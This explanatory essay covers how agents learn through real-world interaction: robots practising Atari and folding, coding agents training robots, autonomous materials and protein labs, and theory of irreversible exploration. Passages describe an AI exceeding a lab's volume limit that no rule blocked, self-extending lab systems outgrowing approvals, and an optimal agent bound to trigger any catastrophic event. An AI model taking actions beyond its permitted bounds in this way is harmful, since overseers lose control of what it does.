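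In most simulations, the game pauses until the agent chooses an action, but here it keeps running. About 165 milliseconds pass between a signal on the screen and the matching joystick movement, not counting the time a neural network needs to decide. That delay is close to a human reaction time, and the game shows ten new frames during it. The agent therefore has to learn to aim for where the ball will be, and a larger network that chooses better actions but takes longer could still lose.

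The agent practised six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for about five and a half hours per run. It improved at all of them, and repeated runs gave similar results. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

The team then built a second robot to the same design, with its own joystick, and tested policies trained for six hours on the first. The policies scored worse on the second robot in all six games, especially those that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In the two games where the team let the agent continue learning on the second robot, its scores improved again.

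If two robots built from the same parts differ enough to spoil a game of Pong, a simulator and a robot may well differ more. The difference between the robots is good evidence for learning on the machine that will do the work, and for continuing to learn there. It is weaker evidence against simulation, because the team has not yet tested simulator-trained policies on the robot. A policy trained in simulation with many randomly varied delays might even cope better with a new joystick than one trained on a single joystick. *Physical Atari* still comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same games exist in both settings and researchers know well how agents learn them in simulation.

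### A year of practice in eight minutes

The Atari robot chooses a new action 15 times a second. If it played for a year without a break, it would take

15 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 473 million steps

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a single graphics chip. In the 15 games measured, the chip computed at least a million steps a second. At that speed, a year of the robot's play takes less than eight minutes.

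Running a game is faster than learning from it, however. When an agent learned from the screen images as it played, 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average, or about 52,000 steps a second. At this rate, the robot's year takes two and a half hours. The robot itself would need 77 days for 100 million steps. (A step covers four frames of the game in both settings, so the comparison is fair.)

A simulator's raw speed can be a poor guide to how fast an agent learns. In *FlashNav* (2026), which trained robots to navigate, increasing the number of simulated copies from 64 to 1,024 made the simulator 3.9 to 8.2 times as fast, depending on the robot. But training for one of these robots became only 1.7 times as fast, because the agent also had to choose actions and update its network. With 1,024 copies, training ran at 31% of the simulator's speed.

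The physics being simulated also has a large effect on speed. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports 1.6 million steps a second for a simulated arm that learns to open a drawer, using eight chips and no camera images, which would slow training. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, balancing a pole on a cart runs at 2 million steps a second on one chip, but pushing a soft object runs at fewer than 9,000. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) reports about 15,000 steps a second for most walking and handling tasks. Its digging task, which models loose material as particles, runs at about 40 steps a second, no matter how many copies the computer runs.

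| Task | Steps per second | Time for 473 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, simulated | 2.03 million | 4 minutes |
| Opening a drawer, simulated, with learning | 1.6 million | 5 minutes |
| Atari, simulated | 1 million | 8 minutes |
| Atari, simulated, with learning from images | 52,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Most walking and handling tasks, simulated | 15,000 | 9 hours |
| Pushing a soft object, simulated | 8,860 | 15 hours |
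| Digging in loose material, simulated | 40 | 137 days |
| Atari, one real robot | 15 | 1 year |

These times are only a rough guide, since a step can represent a different length of time in each simulator, but three real robots acting 15 times a second would take more steps than the digging simulator in the same time. Simulated physics also tends to be least accurate for loose and soft materials, so the case for practising on a real machine is strongest for the materials that are slowest to simulate. The parcel depot handles both rigid boxes, which take little compute to simulate, and half-full bags, which take much more.

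Most of the simulator's speed comes from running many copies at once. In the Atari experiment, 2,048 copies shared the 100 million steps, so each played for only 54 minutes of game time. This took 32 minutes, so each game ran at less than twice its normal speed. That is fast enough for Pong, where a mistake loses a point within seconds. But if a depot customer complained two weeks after a parcel broke, 2,048 simulated depots running at the same pace would take more than eight days to reach the first complaint.

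### How a robot learns from its own attempts at folding

Few laboratories can let a robot move at random for a year, so most physical learning starts from skills that people have demonstrated. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that improves through practice. It succeeds the company's π0, the model behind the surgical robot that took a retractor from a surgeon's hand. Like π0, it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before it began practising, it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

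The training method is called RECAP. After further demonstrations of the task, the robot attempts it many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble and shows it how to recover.

A second network, the value function V, then learns to estimate how far the robot is from success. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large penalty, so if the robot is going to succeed, V is minus the number of steps it still needs. The method uses V to judge each action by its advantage, A, which compares what happened over the next N steps with what V had predicted:

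A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and V estimates that it needs 400 more steps. If the estimate is 330 after 50 steps, A is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If it fumbles a sleeve and the estimate after those 50 steps is still 380, A is −50 − 380 + 400 = −30, so it is 30 steps behind.

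RECAP labels an action as good if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and as bad otherwise. It labels all human corrections as good. The policy trains on all the data, including failures such as fumbled sleeves, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always set to "good". This lets the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. The researchers struggled to improve the policy when they used two established reinforcement learning methods on the same data.

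To test practice without corrections, the researchers had four robots fold T-shirts and shorts. Together, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the policy trained on the results after each round. After both rounds, it folded 50% more items per hour. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made it faster. Even if every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed, the four robots could have completed a round in just over four hours, not counting time between attempts.

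Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert could step in. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original rate after the second. Practice could also fix a specific mistake. When a shirt was laid out a certain way, the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate on shirts laid out this way to 97%, without corrections or new demonstrations.

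These gains are hard to get from demonstrations alone. Demonstrations by remote control leave out many of the mistakes the robot itself makes, and they tend to be slow and cautious. RECAP subtracts a point for every step, so training favors finishing the task faster than the demonstrators did.

### What more robots can and can't speed up

The obvious way to get more physical experience is to use more robots. If the robots never had to wait, four could take the 473 million steps in three months, and 100 could take them in less than four days. Matching the simulated Atari agent's 52,000 steps a second would require about 3,500 robots.

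In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small fleet of robots helps. They gave each of eight two-armed robots its own coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The coding agents read research papers, rewrote the training code, tried the new policies on the robots and studied the recordings. They also copied successful changes from one another.

Learning to push a T-shaped block into position took about five hours with one robot and about two with eight. Learning to insert a pin into a hole took over an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight. Eight robots were therefore only about two and a half times as fast as one. With more robots, the coding agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work, so each robot stood idle more often. The number of tokens (pieces of text) that the language models processed also grew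 faster than the number of robots.

Each experiment also takes longer in the physical world because the results vary more. Xiao and colleagues found that three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, all solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but only one solved it on the real robot, where friction and the robot's own movements varied from trial to trial. (The agents' developers have since released stronger models, which might do better.) When results vary, a lucky run can look like an improvement. To tell reliably whether a change has raised a success rate from 80% to 90%, an engineer needs about 200 trials of each version. At a minute per trial, that comparison would take one robot nearly seven hours.

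### Starting from demonstrations and choosing what to practise

Prior training reduces the number of trials a robot needs. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight tasks, such as folding towels, pouring nuts and taking squeezed orange halves out of a juicer. On average, a task took 1.9 hours of human demonstrations and about 12 hours of the robot's own attempts. The robot made the first 6.8 hours of attempts in batches, and the researchers trained its policy on the recordings between batches. During the remaining 5.3 hours, they updated the policy on fresh attempts to remove the last failures.

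Policies that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded in 68% of trials on average. The batches raised this to 92%, and after the final stage the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials. Most policies had only 50 trials each, too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%. The improvement over imitation is still large, particularly for folding boxes, where success rose from 48% to 100%.

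On a block-pushing task, the trained robot also finished 20 trials in the time it took the expert who recorded the demonstrations to finish 17. This shows that practice can improve a policy beyond the demonstrations it started from. The expert was working by remote control, however, so the robot may still be slower than a person using their hands.

Fourteen hours per task is short because much of the learning took place earlier or elsewhere. The policies in *RL-100* began with people's solutions to each task, and the laundry robot also began with tens of thousands of hours of recorded work. Ten thousand hours is more than a year of continuous operation. The time spent on prior training still counts toward the total, but it is spread over many later tasks.

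A robot can also learn more from each trial by reusing it. The Atari agent stores its experience and learns from each moment more than once. At every update, it uses the four latest moments and 12 chosen at random from its past. A simulated agent that can play another million steps in a second has less need to reuse its experience.

Choosing which starting positions to practise from can also help. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Mulligan* that a policy's failures tend to cluster. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. The failure rate in that quarter was therefore 0.14 × 0.95 / 0.25, or about 53%. In 50 trials from random starting positions, there would be about seven failures to learn from, while 50 trials from the difficult quarter would produce about 27.

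Nobody knows in advance which quarter will be difficult, so Mulligan begins with starting positions spread evenly over the available space. Each later round combines some positions where the policy has just failed with others far from any already tried. If the robot makes a serious mistake, such as dropping the object, the operator first rescues the attempt and then demonstrates the whole task from the same start. Without the full demonstration, the policy might learn to pick up a dropped marker but not to carry one.

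The researchers compared this with a standard method that used random starting positions, giving both the same number of trials with an operator. Their complete system finished 34 percentage points higher at inserting a marker into a holder, 10 points higher at placing a nut on a peg and 16 points higher at threading a cable through two clips. It also had a value function that learned from failed attempts and chose the best of several possible movements, so the choice of starting positions accounts for only part of the gain.

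### How much of the learning was autonomous?

All these agents learned from their own actions in the physical world, but most of them had a great deal of human help.

| Experiment | Human examples | Human help during practice | Who set up the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (Javed and colleagues) | None | None | The game program |
| Folding T-shirts (Amin and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of hours on many tasks, plus demonstrations of folding | People judged each attempt | People |
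| Eight tasks (Lei and colleagues) | 29 to 400 demonstrations per task | A person pressed a key to signal success in seven tasks | Mostly people |
| Markers, nuts and cables (Ankile and colleagues) | 100 demonstrations per task before the first round | An operator took over when the policy failed | The operator |
| Pins and blocks (Xiao and colleagues) | A few minutes of recorded successes and failures to build a success detector | None after the set-up stage | A program that controlled the robot |

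The Atari agent comes closest to learning by itself. It had no demonstrations and explored by choosing a random action in about one of every 64 decisions. But its environment is only partly physical. The screen, camera and joystick are real, while the game runs on a computer that restarts it after a loss and always provides the correct score. If the parcel robot dropped a box, no program would pick it up or tell the robot whether the contents were damaged.

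*ENPIRE* shows how much preparation it takes to automate these jobs for real objects. Before the robots practised by themselves, coding agents wrote programs to limit the robots' movements, detect success and reset the scene, and people assessed and corrected the results. For tasks such as inserting a pin, the reset program started the robot just before the hardest part, with the pin already above the hole. This saves time, but the robot practises less of the task. The coding agents did most of the exploration in the project, searching for better ways to train the robot.

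In the other experiments, people had already found a way to do the task, and the robot looked for improvements close to that method. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's exploration is "largely greedy", meaning that it mostly repeats what already seems best and relies on small random variations and human corrections to find anything new. This is sensible when a bad movement could break a gripper. It can make a fold faster or a grip more reliable, but it is unlikely to discover a method that no person would have considered, whereas AlphaGo's self-play did so in Go.

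A carefully prepared scene can also make a learning method look more capable than it is, so a high success rate there doesn't show that a robot could learn the same task in an ordinary room. Ankile and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot that had to fit a square nut over a peg. One reinforcement learning method succeeded 84% of the time when the nut's starting position varied only a little. When the nut's starting position varied more widely and the peg also moved, the method never succeeded. The success rate of another method, which used human interventions, fell from 94% to 2%.

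One of the robots in *RL-100* made orange juice for shopping mall visitors for seven hours without a failure. It had learned to place the orange and remove the squeezed half, but it pressed the lever by replaying a movement that a person had recorded by guiding the arm.

These experiments are strong evidence that robots can improve through their own attempts, often within a day or two, but much weaker evidence that a robot could explore for months without supervision. Demonstrations take a fixed amount of human time, while resetting the scene or judging the result by hand takes time on every trial. If each reset took 20 seconds, a person would spend 80 hours resetting the scene for the 14,400 parcels that the arm can handle in one day.

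Robots can do useful work while they learn, which can remove some of this extra labor. Physical Intelligence's robot assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging, and Ankile and colleagues found that their robots and operators together completed 98% of the tasks while collecting data. In a working depot, new parcels would keep arriving, so nobody would have to put the old ones back on the belt. The robot would still need to find out which parcels had arrived unbroken.

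## Can a laboratory or another bounded part of the real world be enough?

The robots that folded shirts and inserted pins were improving at tasks people already knew how to do. An agent meant to discover something, such as a new material or a cheaper way to make a medicine, can't copy the answer from anyone. Silver and Sutton both argue that discovery requires contact with reality. A laboratory provides that contact while limiting what the agent can reach, so it might be a compromise between a simulation and the open world.

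### A language model among people who think the earth is flat

In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagines a large language model sent back in time to people who believe the earth is flat. He says the model would remain a flat-earther unless it could interact with the real world, even if it kept improving its own code. Better code might help it learn more from the available texts, but those texts would all describe a flat earth.

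Silver and Sutton make the same argument using a longer span of history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. If the reasoning came from 1,000 years ago, it might have used God, and if it came from 300 years ago, Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without real-world data will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

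The flat-earth example is most convincing if the texts contain only opinions. But old texts also contain observations, such as the curved shadow on the moon during an eclipse, or the southern stars that disappear as a ship sails north. A capable model might detect that these records don't fit a flat earth. The model therefore needs real observations, but it doesn't have to make them all itself. Without some way of acting, though, it can't obtain an observation that nobody has recorded.

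A few well-chosen observations can be enough. Suppose the sun is directly overhead in one town, and a stick's shadow 800 kilometres to the north shows that the sun there is 7.2 degrees from vertical. If the earth is round and the sun is very far away, those 800 kilometres are a fiftieth of the earth's circumference, which is therefore 50 × 800 = 40,000 kilometres. The same shadow fits a flat earth with a small sun about 6,300 kilometres up. Another stick 4,000 kilometres from the first town would distinguish the two, because the sun there would be 36 degrees from vertical on the round earth and about 32 on the flat one.

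A bounded setting is enough only if the agent can make the deciding observation there. In the example of the sticks, the agent could settle the question by asking for one more measurement, without roaming the world. But if its laboratory kept all the sticks in one town, it could measure thousands of noon shadows and still not know the answer.

Acting also lets an agent separate causes from coincidences. Records from the parcel depot might show that boxes with "fragile" stickers break more often than others. To find out whether the stickers cause the damage, the agent would have to remove them from some boxes and leave them on similar ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes scientific knowledge as, roughly, a regularity that holds when someone intervenes.

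Silver's example also points to a problem with his own plan to train agents in simulations. If flat-earthers had written the simulator, its earth would have been flat, and every experiment inside it would have confirmed their belief. An agent might still learn in a simulation how to investigate, for instance by looking for a test where two theories predict different results, and later apply that skill to real data. WIRED found Silver cagey about what his simulations would look like, so it isn't clear whether he has this in mind.

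The argument doesn't apply to formal mathematics. AlphaProof started from human proofs but could go beyond them without observing the physical world, because a proof checker could test each new proof. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

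### How a laboratory chooses its next experiment

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with a program that uses past results to choose new experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program represents current knowledge, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines. The machines carry out the experiment, and the program uses the measurements to update its representation before selecting the next one.

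*The Calibration Turn* treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, like the parcel robot's task. The program can't observe the true state of affairs, ω, so it keeps a probability b(ω) for each possibility. After it takes an action a and measures a result y, the new probability is proportional to

P(y | do(a), ω) · b(ω)

where "do" indicates that the laboratory brought about the condition and did not merely find it.

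Suppose a furnace run fails to produce the intended material, and the cause is equally likely to be too little heat or the wrong starting powder. A hotter run with the same powder would succeed 80% of the time if heat was the problem and 10% of the time if the powder was. If that run succeeds, the probability that heat was the problem rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89. Changing the heat and the powder in the same run might succeed 80% of the time whichever was the problem, but a success would not show which change had helped. A laboratory that needs only one batch should change both, but one that has to make fifty related materials may do better to change one thing at a time.

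### The A-Lab's disputed discoveries

AI programs have predicted millions of inorganic crystals that should be stable, but according to *From prediction to realization*, laboratories had made only several hundred of them. Gerbrand Ceder's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make such materials faster. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

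*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five combinations of starting powders, by analogy with similar materials, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Two more models compared the X-ray pattern with those expected from known and predicted crystals, and estimated how much of the product was the target.

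If no recipe gave a yield above 50%, the laboratory used its own results to design another. It recorded 88 pairs of substances that had reacted with each other, and avoided routes through intermediate products that left little energy to drive the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route through a different intermediate left almost ten times as much energy for that step and raised the yield by about 70%.

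This learning contributed fairly little to the total. In the corrected version of the paper, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets after testing 353 recipes, and 30 of the 36 came from the recipes based on published work. Revising the recipes improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed before. The A-Lab is therefore better evidence that a machine can apply human knowledge of chemistry than that it can go beyond it.

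The correction followed a dispute over what the laboratory had made. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 materials that they counted as full successes in the original paper. The proposed crystal fit the X-ray data very poorly in 18 cases, and three of the materials were already in the standard database.

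The most common problem, found in 24 cases, involved disorder in how atoms are arranged. Magnesium and nickel atoms in a crystal, for example, may alternate in a regular pattern or share the same positions at random. The database of predicted crystals contained only regular patterns, because random ones are hard to compute. It could therefore list the regular version of a compound as undiscovered even if chemists already knew the random version. The robots would then mix the right elements, produce the known version and wrongly record it as a discovery.

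One claimed magnesium nickel oxide, for example, should have produced an extra peak in the X-ray pattern if its atoms were in the predicted order. The pattern lacked that peak and matched a mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other claimed materials were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Ceder replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and, in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called four inconclusive. This list of 36 is different from the one the critics examined. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

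The two sides still disagree about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target, whereas the critics think that if a material differs from a known one only in its order, that order must be proven. The critics have the better case on discovery, since the team no longer claims that the materials were new to science.

The A-Lab's measurements were real, but it interpreted them with a computed catalogue that left out disorder. The same X-ray pattern could fit either an ordered or a disordered structure, so more experiments of the same kind would not have helped. For some pairs of elements, X-rays can barely distinguish order from disorder, so the laboratory would have needed another instrument as well as a better catalogue.

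### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

A more recent experiment had a result that was easier to measure. OpenAI connected GPT-5, the language model it released in August 2025, to Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratory in Boston. The task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The process combines lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, with DNA that encodes the protein, salts, sources of energy and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the light.

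*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, usually with 78 mixtures per plate, each tested four times. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and the robots ran the rest. GPT-5 then received the yields, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project used over 580 plates and about 36,000 mixtures.

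The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the published recipe's 2.39. The $698 figure comes from the earlier publication, not from a side-by-side test in the same laboratory.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Multiplying price by yield gives a cost of about $1,283 for a litre of the new mixture, against $1,676 for the old one. Only about $65 of the $393 difference came from the ingredients that GPT-5 varied. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA. People had apparently fixed the amounts of these in advance, since the robots dispensed the same amounts into every well. GPT-5's main contribution was finding mixtures that still produced more protein with less of the expensive material.

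Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' programs, prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. After GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical wells gave very different yields, the staff changed several solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They bought many of the additional ingredients it suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the $698 recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but so much changed at once that nobody can say how much each change helped.

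The winning yield also came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much, probably because less oxygen reached it. So a result can fail to transfer even from one container to another. The recipe may not transfer to other proteins either. When the researchers tried another top mixture on twelve more proteins, a standard test showed only six clearly, although a more sensitive one detected nine.

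### What makes up the boundary

Both laboratories restricted their programs in several ways at once.

| Limit | A-Lab | Protein laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Powders that are stable in air | A list of ingredients, which people extended |
| Instruments | Four furnaces and one main type of measurement | Dispensers, incubators and light readers |
| Permissions | Only the control computer could reach the internet | Designs had to fit a fixed format, with internet access from the fourth round |
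| Time and budget | Four hours at the chosen temperature | Wells of 20 microlitres, usually for 20 hours |
| Human decisions | People screened the targets | People decided which new ingredients to buy |

Much of a boundary is software. *Words to World* (2026), which tests language models in simulated laboratories, illustrates what such software has to check. Before each operation in its biology laboratory, a program checks the volumes, the state of the pipette tip, the contamination risk, the remaining budget, the order in which the model uses the devices, and whether the model has looked at the scene recently enough. These checks matter because a wrong command to a real laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

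A software boundary blocks only what its rules cover. In one plate that Smith and colleagues ran, GPT-5 had reduced the required amount of a basic solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than the limit allowed. The checking program had no rule against this, so the researchers added one. In another plate, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. They found no other seriously flawed designs among the 480 plates, and the damage was small because a plate is cheap.

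According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), requiring human approval before every routine experiment makes a system less autonomous, but monitoring it with an emergency stop does not necessarily do so. Approval can prevent a bad experiment that an emergency stop could only interrupt, but it takes time. If a chemist spent five minutes on each design, approving 480 plates would take 40 hours, which is manageable over six months, but checking each of 36,000 mixtures would take 3,000 hours.

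Some researchers now want agents to extend the boundary themselves. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that works out which operations an experiment needs, writes the missing robot skills, tests them in simulation and then tries them on real equipment. In its demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in 96 wells, using 19 robotic stages and eight hours at 60 °C. The researchers set the goals and approved the plans. One complete experiment shows that the approach can work, but not how often it does. Because the system writes its own skills, the list of things it can do may grow between one approval and the next.

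### What a laboratory can't observe

Rare events are easy to miss. Suppose a recipe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous gas. In the 353 experiments that the A-Lab ran, the chance of this happening at least once would be only 3.5%. In 36,000 experiments it would be 97%, so the ability to run many trials is a real advantage of automation. But every trial would have to carry the same risk, and the lab would need an instrument that detects the gas, which a machine that measures green light would not do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that there have been too few demonstrations so far to estimate rare hazards.

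Slow effects are another problem. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures, and its program could not choose to heat a sample for longer or regrind it partway through. When people reground some of the products and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Effects that take years are harder to deal with. Engineers often heat a battery to age it faster. If every extra 10 °C doubles the speed of ageing, an extra 40 °C makes it 16 times as fast, so ten years of ageing take seven and a half months. This works only if heat speeds up the same process that would ruin the battery in normal use.

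A laboratory also excludes most human behaviour. Silver and Sutton suggest profit, sales and likes as possible rewards for an agent, but none of these exists inside a laboratory. The protein experiment came closest, because its goal was a price, but the researchers calculated that price from a fixed list of unit costs, mostly taken from the earlier publication. If many companies adopted the new recipe, demand could raise the price of an ingredient and change which mixture is cheapest, and GPT-5 could not have learned this by testing more plates.

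A laboratory is enough to fully answer some questions, such as whether a mixture produces more green protein in a tube. Finding out whether a protein drug helps patients takes more than a laboratory, and Zitnik accordingly includes clinics as well as laboratories among the places where an AI's hypotheses need testing.

### Leaks in both directions

Outside conditions affect even a well-controlled laboratory. The A-Lab handles its powders in open air, where oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour can reach every sample, so the team excluded materials it expected to react with them. In the protein experiment, other customers' work affected the results because some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20 when Ginkgo's laboratory was busy. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times and the batch numbers of the ingredients, so it could account for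 such differences. Without that information, it might have credited a mixture with an improvement caused by longer incubation.

People also have to intervene when something breaks. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that when a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the A-Lab alerts a sleeping graduate student, who logs in and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. This remote connection also makes the laboratory accessible from outside.

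A laboratory can confine its robots more easily than its results. The A-Lab makes several grams of each material so that other people can test it in devices, where it will be exposed to conditions that the laboratory never tried. *Nature* published the A-Lab's claims in 2023, and critics needed months to analyse them in detail. The protein experiment mainly produced information, in the form of recipes that anyone can now read. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that a model's ability to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity, because the same ability could help someone make something harmful.

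A fence or an isolated network doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The depot's engineers could keep a robot arm in its cell indefinitely, but a laboratory has to release materials or recipes to be of much use. The last check therefore has to happen when a result leaves the laboratory, and it has to be careful, because switching off Ginkgo's robots wouldn't recall a recipe that other laboratories had already copied.

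## Can an agent explore an open world without irreversible harm?

Publishing a recipe is irreversible. An agent in the open world encounters many more such actions. It often can't tell in advance which actions can't be undone, and exploring makes it more likely to take one.

### Traps and ergodic environments

A trap is a bad state that no later action can undo. For example, if the parcel arm cuts its own power cable, none of its later commands will have any effect. Theorists call an environment ergodic if it has no traps, so that an agent can get from any state to any other. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent will reach every state whatever policy it follows. He calls an environment weakly communicating if the agent can reach every state by following a suitable policy, so this kind of environment has no traps either.

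Much of the theory of reinforcement learning relies on this assumption. Theorists often measure an agent by its regret, the reward it loses in comparison with the best possible policy. One result that Leike cites says that a certain algorithm's regret after t steps is at most about

d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to another. With 10 states, 4 actions and d = 5, the limit is about 100,000 points after a million steps, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. If each step can earn one point, the agent loses at most 10% of the total. After 100 million steps it loses at most 1%, so its mistakes matter less and less. But if the environment contains a single trap, d is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

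A better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem of irreversible harm during exploration. Suppose a depot has two unlabelled switches, one that doubles the speed of the belt and one that permanently burns out the motor. An agent that can only learn which is which by trying them will destroy the motor half the time, while an agent that touches neither will never get the faster belt. To do better, the agent needs information from another source, such as a label or a person who knows the switches.

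An agent can't do irreversible harm inside a simulation that engineers can reset exactly. In the physical world, a reset is possible only if someone can undo what the agent did. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm can't reach the floor, so it is stuck until a person picks the object up. The paper's algorithm learns to recognise such states, tries to avoid them and asks for help when it ends up in one.

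*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how much learning algorithms depend on resets. Its test environment contains a region that can pull an agent in more strongly than its motors can push it out. As the researchers made the environment less reversible, agents that had to learn without resets got stuck there more often, including agents with policies designed for safety or recovery. Agents with resets kept learning normally. One method, MoReFree, eventually learned to cross the region at high speed without getting caught, but it had fallen in while learning to do so.

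### What it means to be optimal in the long run

An agent in the open world can't expect to do as well as one that knew about every trap from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposes a weaker standard, under which the agent only has to become as good as possible from wherever it currently is.

Let V(t) be the reward that the agent can expect from step t onwards, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(t) be what the best policy could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

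V*(t) − V(t) → 0

in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could simulate, if necessary with random numbers. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. If it made one at step 10, one at step 100, one at step 1,000 and so on, it would have made only six in its first million steps.

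Lattimore and Hutter point out that under both definitions, an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because the best policy couldn't get out either.

They also proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard if it discounts future rewards in any ordinary way. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inq that avoids this limit by exploring at random, more often when it expects to learn more. Randomness allows an agent to explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it can expect to explore about 14 times in the first million steps and about 14 more times in the next trillion.

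### Why such an agent must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then ask what happens in a dangerous world to an agent that meets either standard. They first show that such an agent has to keep trying everything.

Suppose the parcel robot has put its gripper into the belt's drive wheel three times, earned nothing and resolved never to do it again. Now imagine a second depot, identical to the first until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is the highest possible, forever. This is an absurd place, but a program could simulate it, and nothing the robot has seen rules it out. If the robot really is in the second depot and never makes a fourth attempt, it will always fall short of the best policy. A guarantee that covers every computable environment therefore requires the fourth attempt. If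 that one also fails, the same argument requires a fifth, and so on without end. It applies to any sequence of actions that a program can specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. (For a weakly optimal agent, the situation has to come up in more than a vanishing fraction of steps.)

The argument needs the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. If the robot's expected reward were already close to 1, an untried action could hardly improve on it, and the robot could stop exploring. But if the robot can expect at most 0.8, it could always gain another 0.2 if an untried action led to maximal reward. The assumption still allows occasional maximum rewards. Even without it, all the asymptotically optimal agents known when the paper appeared try everything.

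The main theorem follows quickly. Take any event E, and suppose there is a recurring situation in which some short sequence of actions would cause E with a probability of at least ε. The agent will carry out that sequence again and again, and the chance that E still hasn't happened after n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

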